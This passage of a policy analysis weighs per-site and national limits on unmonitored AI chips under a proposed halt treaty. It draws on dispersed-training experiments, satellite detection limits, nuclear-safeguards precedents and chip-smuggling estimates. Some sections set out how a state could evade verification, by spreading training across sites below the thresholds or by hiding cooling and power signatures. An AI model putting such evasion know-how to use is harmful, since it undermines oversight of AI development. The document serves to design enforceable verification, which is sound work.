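A tolerance can apply to a building or to a country. MIRI's 16 H100e is a per-site limit, the most unmonitored compute that anyone may keep in one place. A and B's 2,900 H100e is an aggregate limit, the most that a whole country may contain. If state A has 625 buildings with 16 H100e in each, every building complies with MIRI's limit, but together they hold

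625 × 16 = 10,000 H100e,

more than three times what A and B decided they could tolerate.

### What each limit misses

A per-site limit is easy to state and to check. An inspector who enters a building only has to count the chips there, and a university department with one eight-chip H100 server has nothing to report. However, the limit does not cap the number of buildings. The 625 buildings could belong to 625 universities or to one ministry, and the limit would treat both cases the same.

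An aggregate limit covers the national total, but someone has to count the small holdings. A stock of 2,900 H100e is only about 360 eight-chip servers, and universities and small companies in a large country could easily have that many. B can't know whether the total is 1,000 or 10,000 unless someone counts them, which would mean paperwork that small owners largely avoid under a per-site limit. An aggregate limit also ignores how the chips are arranged. It would allow one hidden cluster of 2,500 H100e, which could train a model faster than the same chips spread across 156 offices.

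Scattered chips could threaten an agreement even if they never worked together while scattered, because their owner might be storing them until a building was ready. Once gathered in one cluster, 10,000 H100e would complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in 29 days, and the owner would not break the per-site limit until the chips began to arrive. The owner might also train a model across the separate sites, in which case the importance of the national total depends on how well those sites can train together.

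### An efficiency factor for dispersed training

For a model of a given quality, the efficiency factor η (the Greek letter eta) is

η = compute needed in one cluster ÷ compute needed across separate sites.

If η is 0.5, the separate sites need twice as many operations, so 10,000 dispersed H100e do the work of 5,000 in one place. Part of the loss is idle time while chips wait for data from other sites. The rest is a loss in learning, because the sites spend much of their time improving slightly different versions of the model. Developers can measure idle time directly, but to measure the loss in learning they have to train a second model in a single cluster for comparison.

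Training is usually divided among many chips by data parallelism, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś and colleagues, 2025) describes as training several copies of a model on different data and then synchronising them. Conventionally, the copies synchronise after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train this way over household internet connections. DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each copy train alone for up to 500 steps before the copies combine their results. This reduces communication by up to 500-fold, but the copies drift apart between synchronisations, and the results get worse as the number of copies grows.

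Epoch AI concludes from later experiments that going from one site to eight cuts effective compute by a factor of 1.5, which makes η about 0.67. If every further eightfold increase in sites has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one cluster, and 625 sites would need 3.5 times as much. For 625 sites, η would then be about 0.28.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), MIRI researcher Robi Rahman uses a simulator to estimate η for sites that stay within the 16 H100e limit. The simulator gives 0.80 for two sites, 0.37 for 34 and 0.15 for 625. By the two estimates, the 10,000 H100e in A's 625 buildings would be equivalent to between 1,500 and 2,850 in one cluster. They would complete the equivalent of a 10^25 FLOP run in 102 to 190 days. A and B expect to discover a covert project within 100 days, so even at the higher estimate this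 network would fall just short of their activity limit. It would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in only 10 to 19 days.

Rahman makes a second deduction because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so a dispersed project may have to train a smaller model on far more data than is ideal. For the 625 sites, this multiplies the result by another 0.32. After about two years, the network would have a model that a well-planned single cluster could match with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman considers this deduction too harsh when the mismatch is modest, because developers often prefer smaller models that are cheaper to run. Here, though, the model would be trained on 26 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

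Epoch AI's rule can also help judge how strict a per-site limit should be. Three of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared start regulating a site at different thresholds. For each threshold, the table shows 10,000 H100e spread across sites just below it.

| Largest unregulated site | Sites needed | η | Worth in one cluster | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e (MIRI) | 625 | 0.28 | 2,850 H100e | 102 days |
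| 100 H100e (*A Narrow Path*) | 100 | 0.41 | 4,070 H100e | 71 days |
| 1,000 H100e (Aguirre) | 10 | 0.64 | 6,380 H100e | 45 days |

Lowering the limit for each site from 1,000 H100e to 16 cuts what the same chips can do by more than half, but together they could still do harm. It also means their owner has to keep more than 60 times as many sites secret.

A few large sites would lose much less. By Epoch AI's rule, if A divided the 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP among three sites too small for B to find, the run would take about 123 days instead of 100. Adding a fourth site of the same size would bring it back under 100 days.

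### The largest dispersed runs so far

Several groups have trained models across separate sites since 2024, mostly because they want to build large models without owning a large data centre. The biggest published run produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 sites trained it over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and about 17 sites contributed at any one time. The sites spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The figure was about 82 per cent for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with only 10 billion parameters, trained across up to 14 sites.

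The finished model performed respectably. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 80.6 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 and 84.3. The two models differ in their data and training recipes, so these scores don't give a value for η. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) compares Covenant-72B to a standard model of 2023 or 2024. Consilience, a dispersed model with 40 billion parameters, did much worse in the same MMLU comparison, scoring 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would achieve on a test with four choices per question.

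*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run with much smaller contributors. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. Each held only part of the model. For the same computing power, the network processed 63 per cent as many tokens as a cluster of H100s, and the model learned almost as well as one trained in a single place. That suggests an η slightly below 0.63, well above Rahman's 0.15 for 625 sites. Splitting each copy of the model among several contributors probably explains part of the difference, because it leaves fewer complete copies to diverge.

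The company Macrocosmos tried the same approach with a larger model. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that 48 separate chips in five American data centres trained a 100-billion-parameter model at about 65 per cent of the speed of chips in one place. Synchronisation took a further 18 per cent of the time, which would lower the overall speed to about 53 per cent. The run stopped after 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to produce a useful model, so it provides evidence about training speed but hardly any about how well the model learns.

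Google's researchers have worked on dividing training among a few large data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. Training was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation would have allowed, and the model's benchmark results equalled those of ordinary training. The accompanying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), also reports a simulation with 2.4 million chips. As a single group, the chips did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, because every failure interrupted the whole group. Dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the figure to 86 per cent. For very large runs, this gain could offset some of the loss in learning.

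| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Sites | Training compute | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 18% of time idle |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.5% of time idle |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 37% fewer tokens for the same computing power |
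| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 chips in 5 data centres | 6.6 × 10^20 FLOP | 35% slower, before synchronisation |
| Google DeepMind | 12 billion | Not given | 4 regions | Not given | None on benchmarks |

### What nobody has tested at frontier scale

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, and about half of what MIRI's draft would allow in a single training run. It was a fairly large model trained at few sites, while Pluralis-8B was a small model trained by many contributors. A frontier run on hundreds of small sites would need to combine a large model with many sites.

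The estimates of η rest on a long extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and applied them to models up to 300 times as large, with up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it a robust result that dispersed training can exceed the proposed limits, but regards the exact values above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain. More pessimistic assumptions about one technique would roughly halve the useful output of a network of 2,000 sites. Google's resilience figures are also partly hypothetical, since its team used on the order of a thousand physical chips and simulated the rest.

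Epoch AI is optimistic that slow connections won't limit dispersed training soon, although developers haven't yet tried many of the remedies at scale or in combination. It found that the compute used in the largest dispersed runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It still doesn't expect dispersed runs to catch up this decade, because volunteers are unlikely to pool enough chips.

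This forecast is less reassuring for an arms agreement than it sounds, because a government with 10,000 hidden chips doesn't have to recruit volunteers or make a profit. Large companies could also adopt the method for their own reasons. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run across about a dozen large sites, which could draw electricity from many places. If such runs became normal, B could no longer assume that a site too small for a forbidden run on its own was harmless.

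### Research and running models lose less

Separate sites don't need to exchange anything to run separate copies of a finished model. At 8 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it fits in the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts could run roughly as many copies in 375 offices, with 16 in each, as in one hall, so η is close to 1 for this use.

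The same holds for small experiments. Each attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's study of research skill ran on a single H100. In 90 days, 625 sites with 16 chips each could run 540,000 such attempts, though the results would be hard to test at scale.

Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case, because separate sites can generate attempts independently while a smaller group of chips updates the model. Epoch AI cites INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 contributors generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

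A per-site limit of 16 H100e therefore protects best against large training runs from scratch. It protects much less against an RL run like Xiaomi's, because 30 sites with 16 H100e each would provide the 480 chips.

### MIRI's revised definition of a cluster

MIRI's draft was not meant to allow such networks. Its original definition counts chips together if they are in the same place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over any network. Under that definition, A's 625 buildings would have counted as a single illegal cluster as soon as they began a joint training run.

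Every run in the table used connections slower than 25 gigabits a second, so only the rule about working together would have covered them. But it is hard to prove that sites are working together. An inspector who found 16 chips in an office would see a lawful site, and its owner could deny any link to the other sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the agreement had not sufficiently dealt with this threat.

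The revised definition adds a memory threshold. A cluster now has to be registered and monitored if it exceeds either 16 H100e in computing speed or 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Chips differ in how much memory they have for their speed, so under the old rule a site could have three times as much memory as 16 H100s without having to register. Memory determines how large a model each site can hold. Rahman estimates that the new threshold cuts the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

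The change makes evasion more expensive, but not prohibitively so. Rahman estimates that a dispersed project could reach 10^24 FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 with $31 million and 10^26 with $3.8 billion. The memory threshold would add about 50 per cent to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model, or some $15 million. MIRI's earlier announcement said the cost would nearly double. A government could easily afford either increase. More usefully, an evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and would therefore have to involve many more people who might reveal the project.

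Rahman rates the burden on ordinary owners as low. Workstations with four to eight graphics cards, single H100 servers and most rendering farms stay below the threshold, but some newer and older equipment would not. By Rahman's figures for Nvidia's GB200 racks, eight chips of that generation amount to about 18 H100e and 1,536 gigabytes, so a single server would exceed both thresholds. Each of the sites that trained Covenant-72B would have had to register for the same reason. A department with 20 older A100 chips of 80 gigabytes each has only about 6 H100e, but its 1,600 gigabytes of memory would require it to register for the first time. Rahman says in one place that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would need to register, but that doesn't follow from a threshold of 1,280.

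As chips improve, the limit will cover more individual servers. MIRI could raise the threshold to exempt their owners, but each permitted site would then be more useful to an evader.

### Two precedents for exempting small amounts

Nuclear inspectors also exempt small amounts of material, but they know how much is exempt. The IAEA's 1972 model agreement, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, lets a state ask the agency to exempt material from safeguards. Paragraph 36 covers special uses, such as a few grams in a measuring instrument. Paragraph 37 allows other exemptions but caps their total across the whole state. The state may never have more than one kilogram of exempt "special fissionable material", which includes plutonium and enriched uranium.

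The cap counts a kilogram of plutonium in full but counts uranium for less the lower its enrichment. For uranium below 20 per cent, the rule multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so 80 kg at 5 per cent uses up the whole allowance. Converting chips to H100e likewise lets one cap cover items of very different usefulness.

One kilogram is an eighth of the significant quantity for plutonium. For natural uranium, which needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb, the cap is ten tonnes, a full significant quantity. If A and B copied the stricter ratio, they could exempt an eighth of their 2,900 H100e, or about 45 eight-chip servers per country, which would be far too few to cover even the universities.

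The procedure may be more useful to them than the ratio. The IAEA grants these exemptions only on request, so it has a record of what it has exempted. In the United States, the government makes the request under *Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, a rule of the country's nuclear regulator, the NRC. Paragraph 38 also provides for safeguards to resume if someone stores or processes exempt material together with safeguarded material. MIRI's exemption, by contrast, is automatic, so nobody has to know that an exempt site exists.

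The second precedent is the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), since rescinded, which would have required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million units of "total processing performance" per buyer each year. This measure combines a chip's speed with the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has 15,840 units, so a buyer could have received about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Buyers in China and other restricted countries could not use the exemption.

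The rule made it hard for buyers to get around the limit by splitting an order. It added up a buyer's shipments from all exporters and treated a parent company and its subsidiaries as one buyer. Exporters had to send the government a certificate from each buyer, and buyers had to report when they reached the limit.

But the rule did not cap the exempt total for a country. Most countries had an allocation of 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, about 50,000 H100s, and only licensed chips counted towards it. Ten buyers who each used the full exemption in all three years would have brought in another 51,000 outside the allocation. The limit for one buyer was also very high for a halt, since 1,700 H100s in one cluster could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 17 days. The exemption suited a rule meant to slow the build-up of large clusters abroad, but it would defeat an agreement like MIRI's.

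### One limit or both

The table applies the limits to three situations in state A. In the last column, the parties keep both limits and require sellers and owners to report small holdings, but don't monitor what the chips do.

| Unmonitored chips in state A | 16 H100e per site only | 2,900 H100e in total only | Both, with small holdings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden cluster of 2,000 H100e | Breach | Allowed | Breach |
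| 625 hidden sites of 16 H100e | Allowed, unless inspectors prove that the sites work together | Breach | Breach |
| 500 laboratories with one eight-chip H100 server each | Allowed | Breach | Allowed, under a separate cap |

A per-site limit alone would suit an agreement whose parties were confident that small sites could not train a model together. After the training runs of 2025 and 2026, B has little reason to rely on that assumption, although those runs don't establish that hundreds of small sites could train a frontier model.

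A national total alone matches the danger better than a site limit does, because it follows from the forbidden activity. But it would let A put almost its whole allowance into one efficient cluster. It would also put A in breach because of 500 innocent laboratories whose servers add up to 4,000 H100e. B would then have to accuse A of cheating or ignore the breach, and after ignoring it once, B would find the total hard to enforce.

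If an agreement used both limits, the per-site limit would determine which sites inspectors monitor, and the national total would determine how many chips can go unreported. The laboratories would report a serial number and an address, as the exporters' certificates recorded small orders under the Diffusion Rule, and their chips would no longer count towards the 2,900. These chips would need their own cap, as exempt nuclear material does, because a government could still direct the laboratories to work together. By Epoch AI's rule, 500 sites with 8 H100e each are equivalent to a single cluster of about 1,200 H100e, which could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about eight months.

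Negotiators should count every unreported chip in full. If they discounted unreported chips in the same way, A could have 10,000 of them in small sites before B objected. The discount applies only to training, depends on methods that are still improving, and disappears when the owner moves the chips into one building.

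## How much hidden compute can be found today

State B can enforce a limit only on chips it might find. For a per-site limit, B needs to know the smallest data centre it can detect using satellites, power records and informants. For a national total, it needs to know how many chips A could have obtained without leaving records that lead to them. Research on detecting data centres suggests that B could find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if A isn't hiding them. Chip sales and smuggling cases suggest that a large country could hold several hundred thousand H100e that its rivals can't locate.

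### Why the search for existing chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten (July 2026) divide enforcement into three jobs for inspectors: stopping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared.

As the number of chips needed for a violation falls, more owners have enough to commit one, so monitoring known chips gets more expensive, but it still works. Every chip sits in a building with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on the power supply and network. Inspectors monitor each chip individually, so detection doesn't depend on a violation being large. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, they can cut the power to the whole building from a single point.

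An agreement signed now might need that last resort from the first day. David (in Somerville) (2026) argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking workloads aren't ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. David claims no expertise, but Koopmanschap and Barten also say that these tools are unfinished.

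Tracking new chips also remains effective, because few companies make the parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips require. Governments could halt production at any factory they could not track. Stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier when a violation requires fewer of them, but Koopmanschap and Barten see no cluster size at which tracking stops working.

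Finding undeclared chips is harder because inspectors don't know where to look. Smaller sites are harder to find because more ordinary buildings resemble them, they employ fewer people who might talk, and they leave fewer permits and sales records. If tracking new chips works, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this search determines whether verification succeeds, but not that researchers should concentrate on it, since progress may be easier on the other two jobs.

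### What a hidden site looks like from outside

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually has to be outdoors. That equipment is the main feature that lets an analyst tell a data centre from a warehouse. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's results for four sizes of site. The load at the largest size is scaled up from the others.

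| Size of site | Continuous load | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very little | Good; concealment is difficult but possible |
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Large data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills | Fairly good, unless someone hides it |
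| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much lower |
| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-sized businesses | Almost none from outside |

A site with 10,000 H100e can be spotted by its cooling plant, which is unusually large for the building. The chips fit into about 2,000 square metres but need a tall array of cooling towers on the ground. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones, and some of the smaller buildings' towers are compact rooftop units that look different. An analyst who sees a large array beside a small building therefore has good reason to investigate.

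Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites lack this clue. A site of 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that many hospitals and hotels also have. A site of 100 H100e fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses the same outdoor equipment as an ordinary business. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but these also show only the outside, and a state can close its airspace to drones and aircraft.

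Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But the records also become less useful as data centres get smaller, because there are more sites to check. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, although that count probably misses some Chinese and company-owned sites. Inspectors could plausibly check that many. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, so the number above 1 megawatt is between 1,325 and 30,000. At the IAEA's rate of about 2,900 field inspections a year, visiting them all would take between six months and ten years. These estimates also include only buildings that somebody has identified as data centres. A hidden one might look like a cold store or a telephone exchange, which also draw steady power.

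Other methods can help confirm a suspicion but seldom raise one. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from fans and compressors, even those underground, but the sensors have to be near the site. Intercepting communications reveals little about training, because most of the distinctive traffic stays inside the cluster, and the owner can also disconnect the cluster from the internet.

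### How strong is the evidence for 10,000?

The figure of 10,000 H100e rests largely on one piece of open research, a satellite surveillance classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts. It missed all four below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Clymer labelled the smallest a small university cluster.

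Four sites are too few to establish a detection rate. A classifier that finds half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also leaves a gap between 3.2 megawatts, the size of the largest site the classifier missed, and 10 megawatts, so the method might work down to 4,000 H100e or fail just below 10,000. The argument about cooling towers makes a boundary between 5 and 10 megawatts plausible. Because it relies on engineering data instead of Clymer's sample, the two together are better evidence than either alone.

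Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a single study can show that sites of a certain size are detectable, but can't establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. More searching, or a combination of independent methods, might also find smaller sites. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw a suspicious amount of power. Scher and colleagues take a similar view of which sites can be found, but theirs is also an untested judgement.

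Deliberate concealment raises the floor. Clymer used a classifier to look for data centres whose owners had no particular reason to disguise them, while a government could generate its own electricity, dampen vibrations, build underground or put its chips in a large factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out if such measures are used. They consider their analysis of concealment too limited to narrow this range. B should therefore treat 10,000 H100e as the floor for a careless opponent and assume a higher one for a competent government, though nobody has measured how much higher.

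### What the sales records show

B can also start from the number of chips in the world and subtract those whose owners it knows. In the Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are not attributed to a particular company. About 1.12 million of these belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the unattributed chips. That would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster.

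The 20.2 million figure is probably in H100e rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's smuggling research equates 660,000 H100e with roughly 3 per cent of the world's compute, which implies a similar total of about 22 million H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe the other 15.7 million as traced, which suggests more precision than the data have, because nobody followed individual chips to their owners. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold, mainly from Nvidia's revenue, then divides them among the largest buyers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending figures. The rest go into a category called "Other", which has no complete breakdown. This method works for showing which companies own the most compute, but it would give little help to an inspector who had to find a particular 10,000 chips.

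The figures can be uncertain even for a well-known buyer such as Meta. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 chips that year from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. Meta may have changed its plans or bought newer chips instead, so the difference of 116,000 isn't evidence that any chips are missing. But it is more than eleven times the size of a site that satellites should be able to find. Across all the named owners, a 5 per cent error would be 785,000 H100e, more than three-quarters of the million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain.

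Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. A separate Epoch AI survey of large data centres, which Koopmanschap and Barten also cite, located sites with only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips. The survey used public documents and satellite images and looked only for the biggest facilities, so governments could do much better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that public information about data centres is often incomplete. An agreement could require owners to supply the missing information, but owners hiding chips would have a reason to refuse or lie.

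### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling gives a more direct indication of how many chips can escape a government's controls. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China.

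The estimate combines two calculations, the first of which counts chips leaving lawful supply chains. Court cases and press investigations have described nearly 300,000 H100e being diverted or going missing, mostly in two large cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. In the other, the Singaporean company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to roughly 111,000 H100e.

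Most of these allegations remain unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI discounts the total for both reasons, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. It assumes, at the median, that investigators have detected about a quarter of the trade, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other calculation starts from the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes that there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and that each dealer sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year for most of the period. It adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gives 700,000 H100e, with an even wider interval. Epoch AI combines the two results, giving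 more weight to the count of diverted chips.

The agreement between the two figures is encouraging, but they rest partly on the same evidence because several cases appear in both sets. Epoch AI also notes that averaging the two calculations narrows the interval and raises the median. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. If investigators have detected 10 per cent of it instead of 80, the same cases imply eight times as many chips.

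Earlier estimates were lower, partly because they covered a shorter period. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips (159,000 H100e) for that year, well within the CNAS range. Its estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, about three times as much. Smugglers moved more chips in 2025, and about half of those chips were from Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation.

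Newer evidence is consistent with this total but does not replace it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. Some of these may be the same chips as in the earlier cases, so adding them to the 660,000 could count them twice. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted chips still appear to reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipment through South-East Asia.

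Many of the chips smuggled into China probably run in the data centres of ordinary companies, so the Chinese government could find and declare most of them if it wanted to comply with an agreement. If it wanted to cheat, it could leave them off its declaration, and the exporters' sales records would place them in Malaysia or Singapore. A rival that relied on those records would underestimate China's stock by several hundred thousand H100e. Dealers would also stop advertising once it became a crime to own an undeclared chip, so the rival would lose one of its best sources.

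American export controls are a weaker test of smugglers than an agreement would be. They don't oblige China to declare anything or admit inspectors, and Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling the chips. Inspectors in both countries and serial numbers on every chip would make new smuggling harder, but the chips already smuggled into China would still be there.

### How much could stay unmonitored

The AI Futures Project estimates that China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's compute despite an American search (80 per cent interval). The 0.1 per cent figure is the optimistic end of that range, not the expected result. At the present world stock, the range is about 20,000 to 280,000 H100e.

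Astral Codex Ten's pessimistic estimate is that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, leaving 1.5 per cent hidden. The reasoning is that most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly report that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that states could declare.

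These shares are much more optimistic than the public records, which locate 15 per cent of chips and assign 78 per cent to an owner. A large improvement is believable, because cooperating governments could open company accounts, demand electricity bills and enter buildings, which outside researchers cannot do. It is less clear that they could reach 98.5 per cent. Customer records are most likely to miss chips that have already been diverted, and Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling into China alone is more than twice the 1.5 per cent that would remain unaccounted for. The AI Futures Project's range would hold only if the search found most of those smuggled chips or honest Chinese owners declared them.

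The share could also fall because lawful production grew. The 660,000 would be only 0.33 per cent of the 200 million H100e that the scenario expects by 2029, well within the range, even though nobody would have found any of them. If smuggling grew at the same rate as production, the share would not change.

### The tolerances against the evidence

The table lists these quantities in order of size, along with the tolerances for a halt, for a cap on the covert share of world compute, and for an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs. The shares assume a world stock of 20.2 million H100e, roughly the total at the end of 2025. The stock has grown since then, so any amount that hasn't grown would be a smaller share today.

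| Quantity | What it is | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt: no run of 10^24 FLOP within 90 days | Tolerance | 320 | 0.002% |
| Halt: no run of 10^25 FLOP within 90 days | Tolerance | 3,200 | 0.02% |
| Smallest site that satellites can usually find, without concealment | Evidence | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Single concealed site that nobody can rule out | Evidence | 10,000–100,000 | 0.05–0.5% |
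| Compute that could stay hidden under Plan A | Evidence | 20,000–280,000 | 0.1–1.4% |
| Relative cap, using the covert shares modelled for Plan A | Tolerance | 50,000–300,000 | 0.25–1.5% |
| Warning of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP within 100 days | Tolerance | 145,000 | 0.7% |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | Evidence | 290,000–1.6 million | 1.4–8% |
| Left over after further tracing of owners | Evidence | About 1 million | 5% |
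| Not yet attributed to a particular company | Evidence | 4.5 million | 22% |

Far more compute can be hidden today than a halt could tolerate. The smallest site that satellites can usually find is three times the tolerance for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 31 times the tolerance for 10^24. The median estimate for smuggled chips is about 200 times the tolerance for the larger run and 2,000 times the tolerance for the smaller. Better satellites won't close a gap that large, so a halt would depend mainly on the other protections in MIRI's draft, such as whistleblowers and the ban on research.

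Studies of verification don't contradict this. Baker and colleagues have in mind thousands of chips. Part of that range is below the size that satellites can usually find, so inspectors would need other methods for the smaller cases. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) outlines workable ways to verify several kinds of AI agreement, but Koopmanschap and Barten list it among the proposals that set no compute threshold. It therefore can't settle whether inspectors could enforce a limit of a particular size.

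A relative cap comes much closer. The share of compute that the AI Futures Project expects to stay hidden almost exactly matches the share under which it thinks Plan A would still work. The same group produced both estimates, so the match is not a fully independent check. If a covert project gathered all 660,000 smuggled H100e, it would have over 3 per cent of the present world stock, and nobody has published a calculation of how Plan A would fare against that. Koopmanschap and Barten also can't rule out a single concealed site large enough to hold the 50,000 H100e at the lower end of the cap.

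The warning agreement is enforceable against a single site, because a cluster of 145,000 H100e would draw about 145 megawatts and be very difficult to hide. A state could instead divide the work among sites of 9,700 H100e, each just too small for satellites to pick out reliably. It would need about 29 of these sites, with 281,000 H100e in total, according to Epoch AI's rule for dispersed training. That total is slightly below the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips, so a large country may already have the hardware. To use it, the state would have to build, power and staff 29 secret data centres and keep everyone involved quiet for more than three months.

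## Detection probability, deadlines and false alarms

State B has to decide whether to respond to the 6,000 chips missing from A's accounts with an inspection, an accusation or no action. The tolerance of 2,900 H100e doesn't settle this, because B's estimate of the gap may be wrong by thousands of chips. To turn a tolerance into a test, the parties have to agree how large a gap triggers an alarm, how often the alarm may be wrong, and how soon it must be raised.

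### Missed violations and false alarms

Detection probability is the chance that a test raises an alarm when a given amount is missing, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when nothing is missing. B can catch more violations by setting the alarm at a smaller gap, but more clerical errors will also trigger it, and only more accurate accounts improve both figures at once.

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA's advisers recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent with a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Inspectors often plan for a lower detection probability. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) gives 90 per cent as the "high" level and 20 per cent as the "low" level. The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50 per cent and mentions 1 per cent as a typical false-alarm rate.

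### How accurate the accounts have to be

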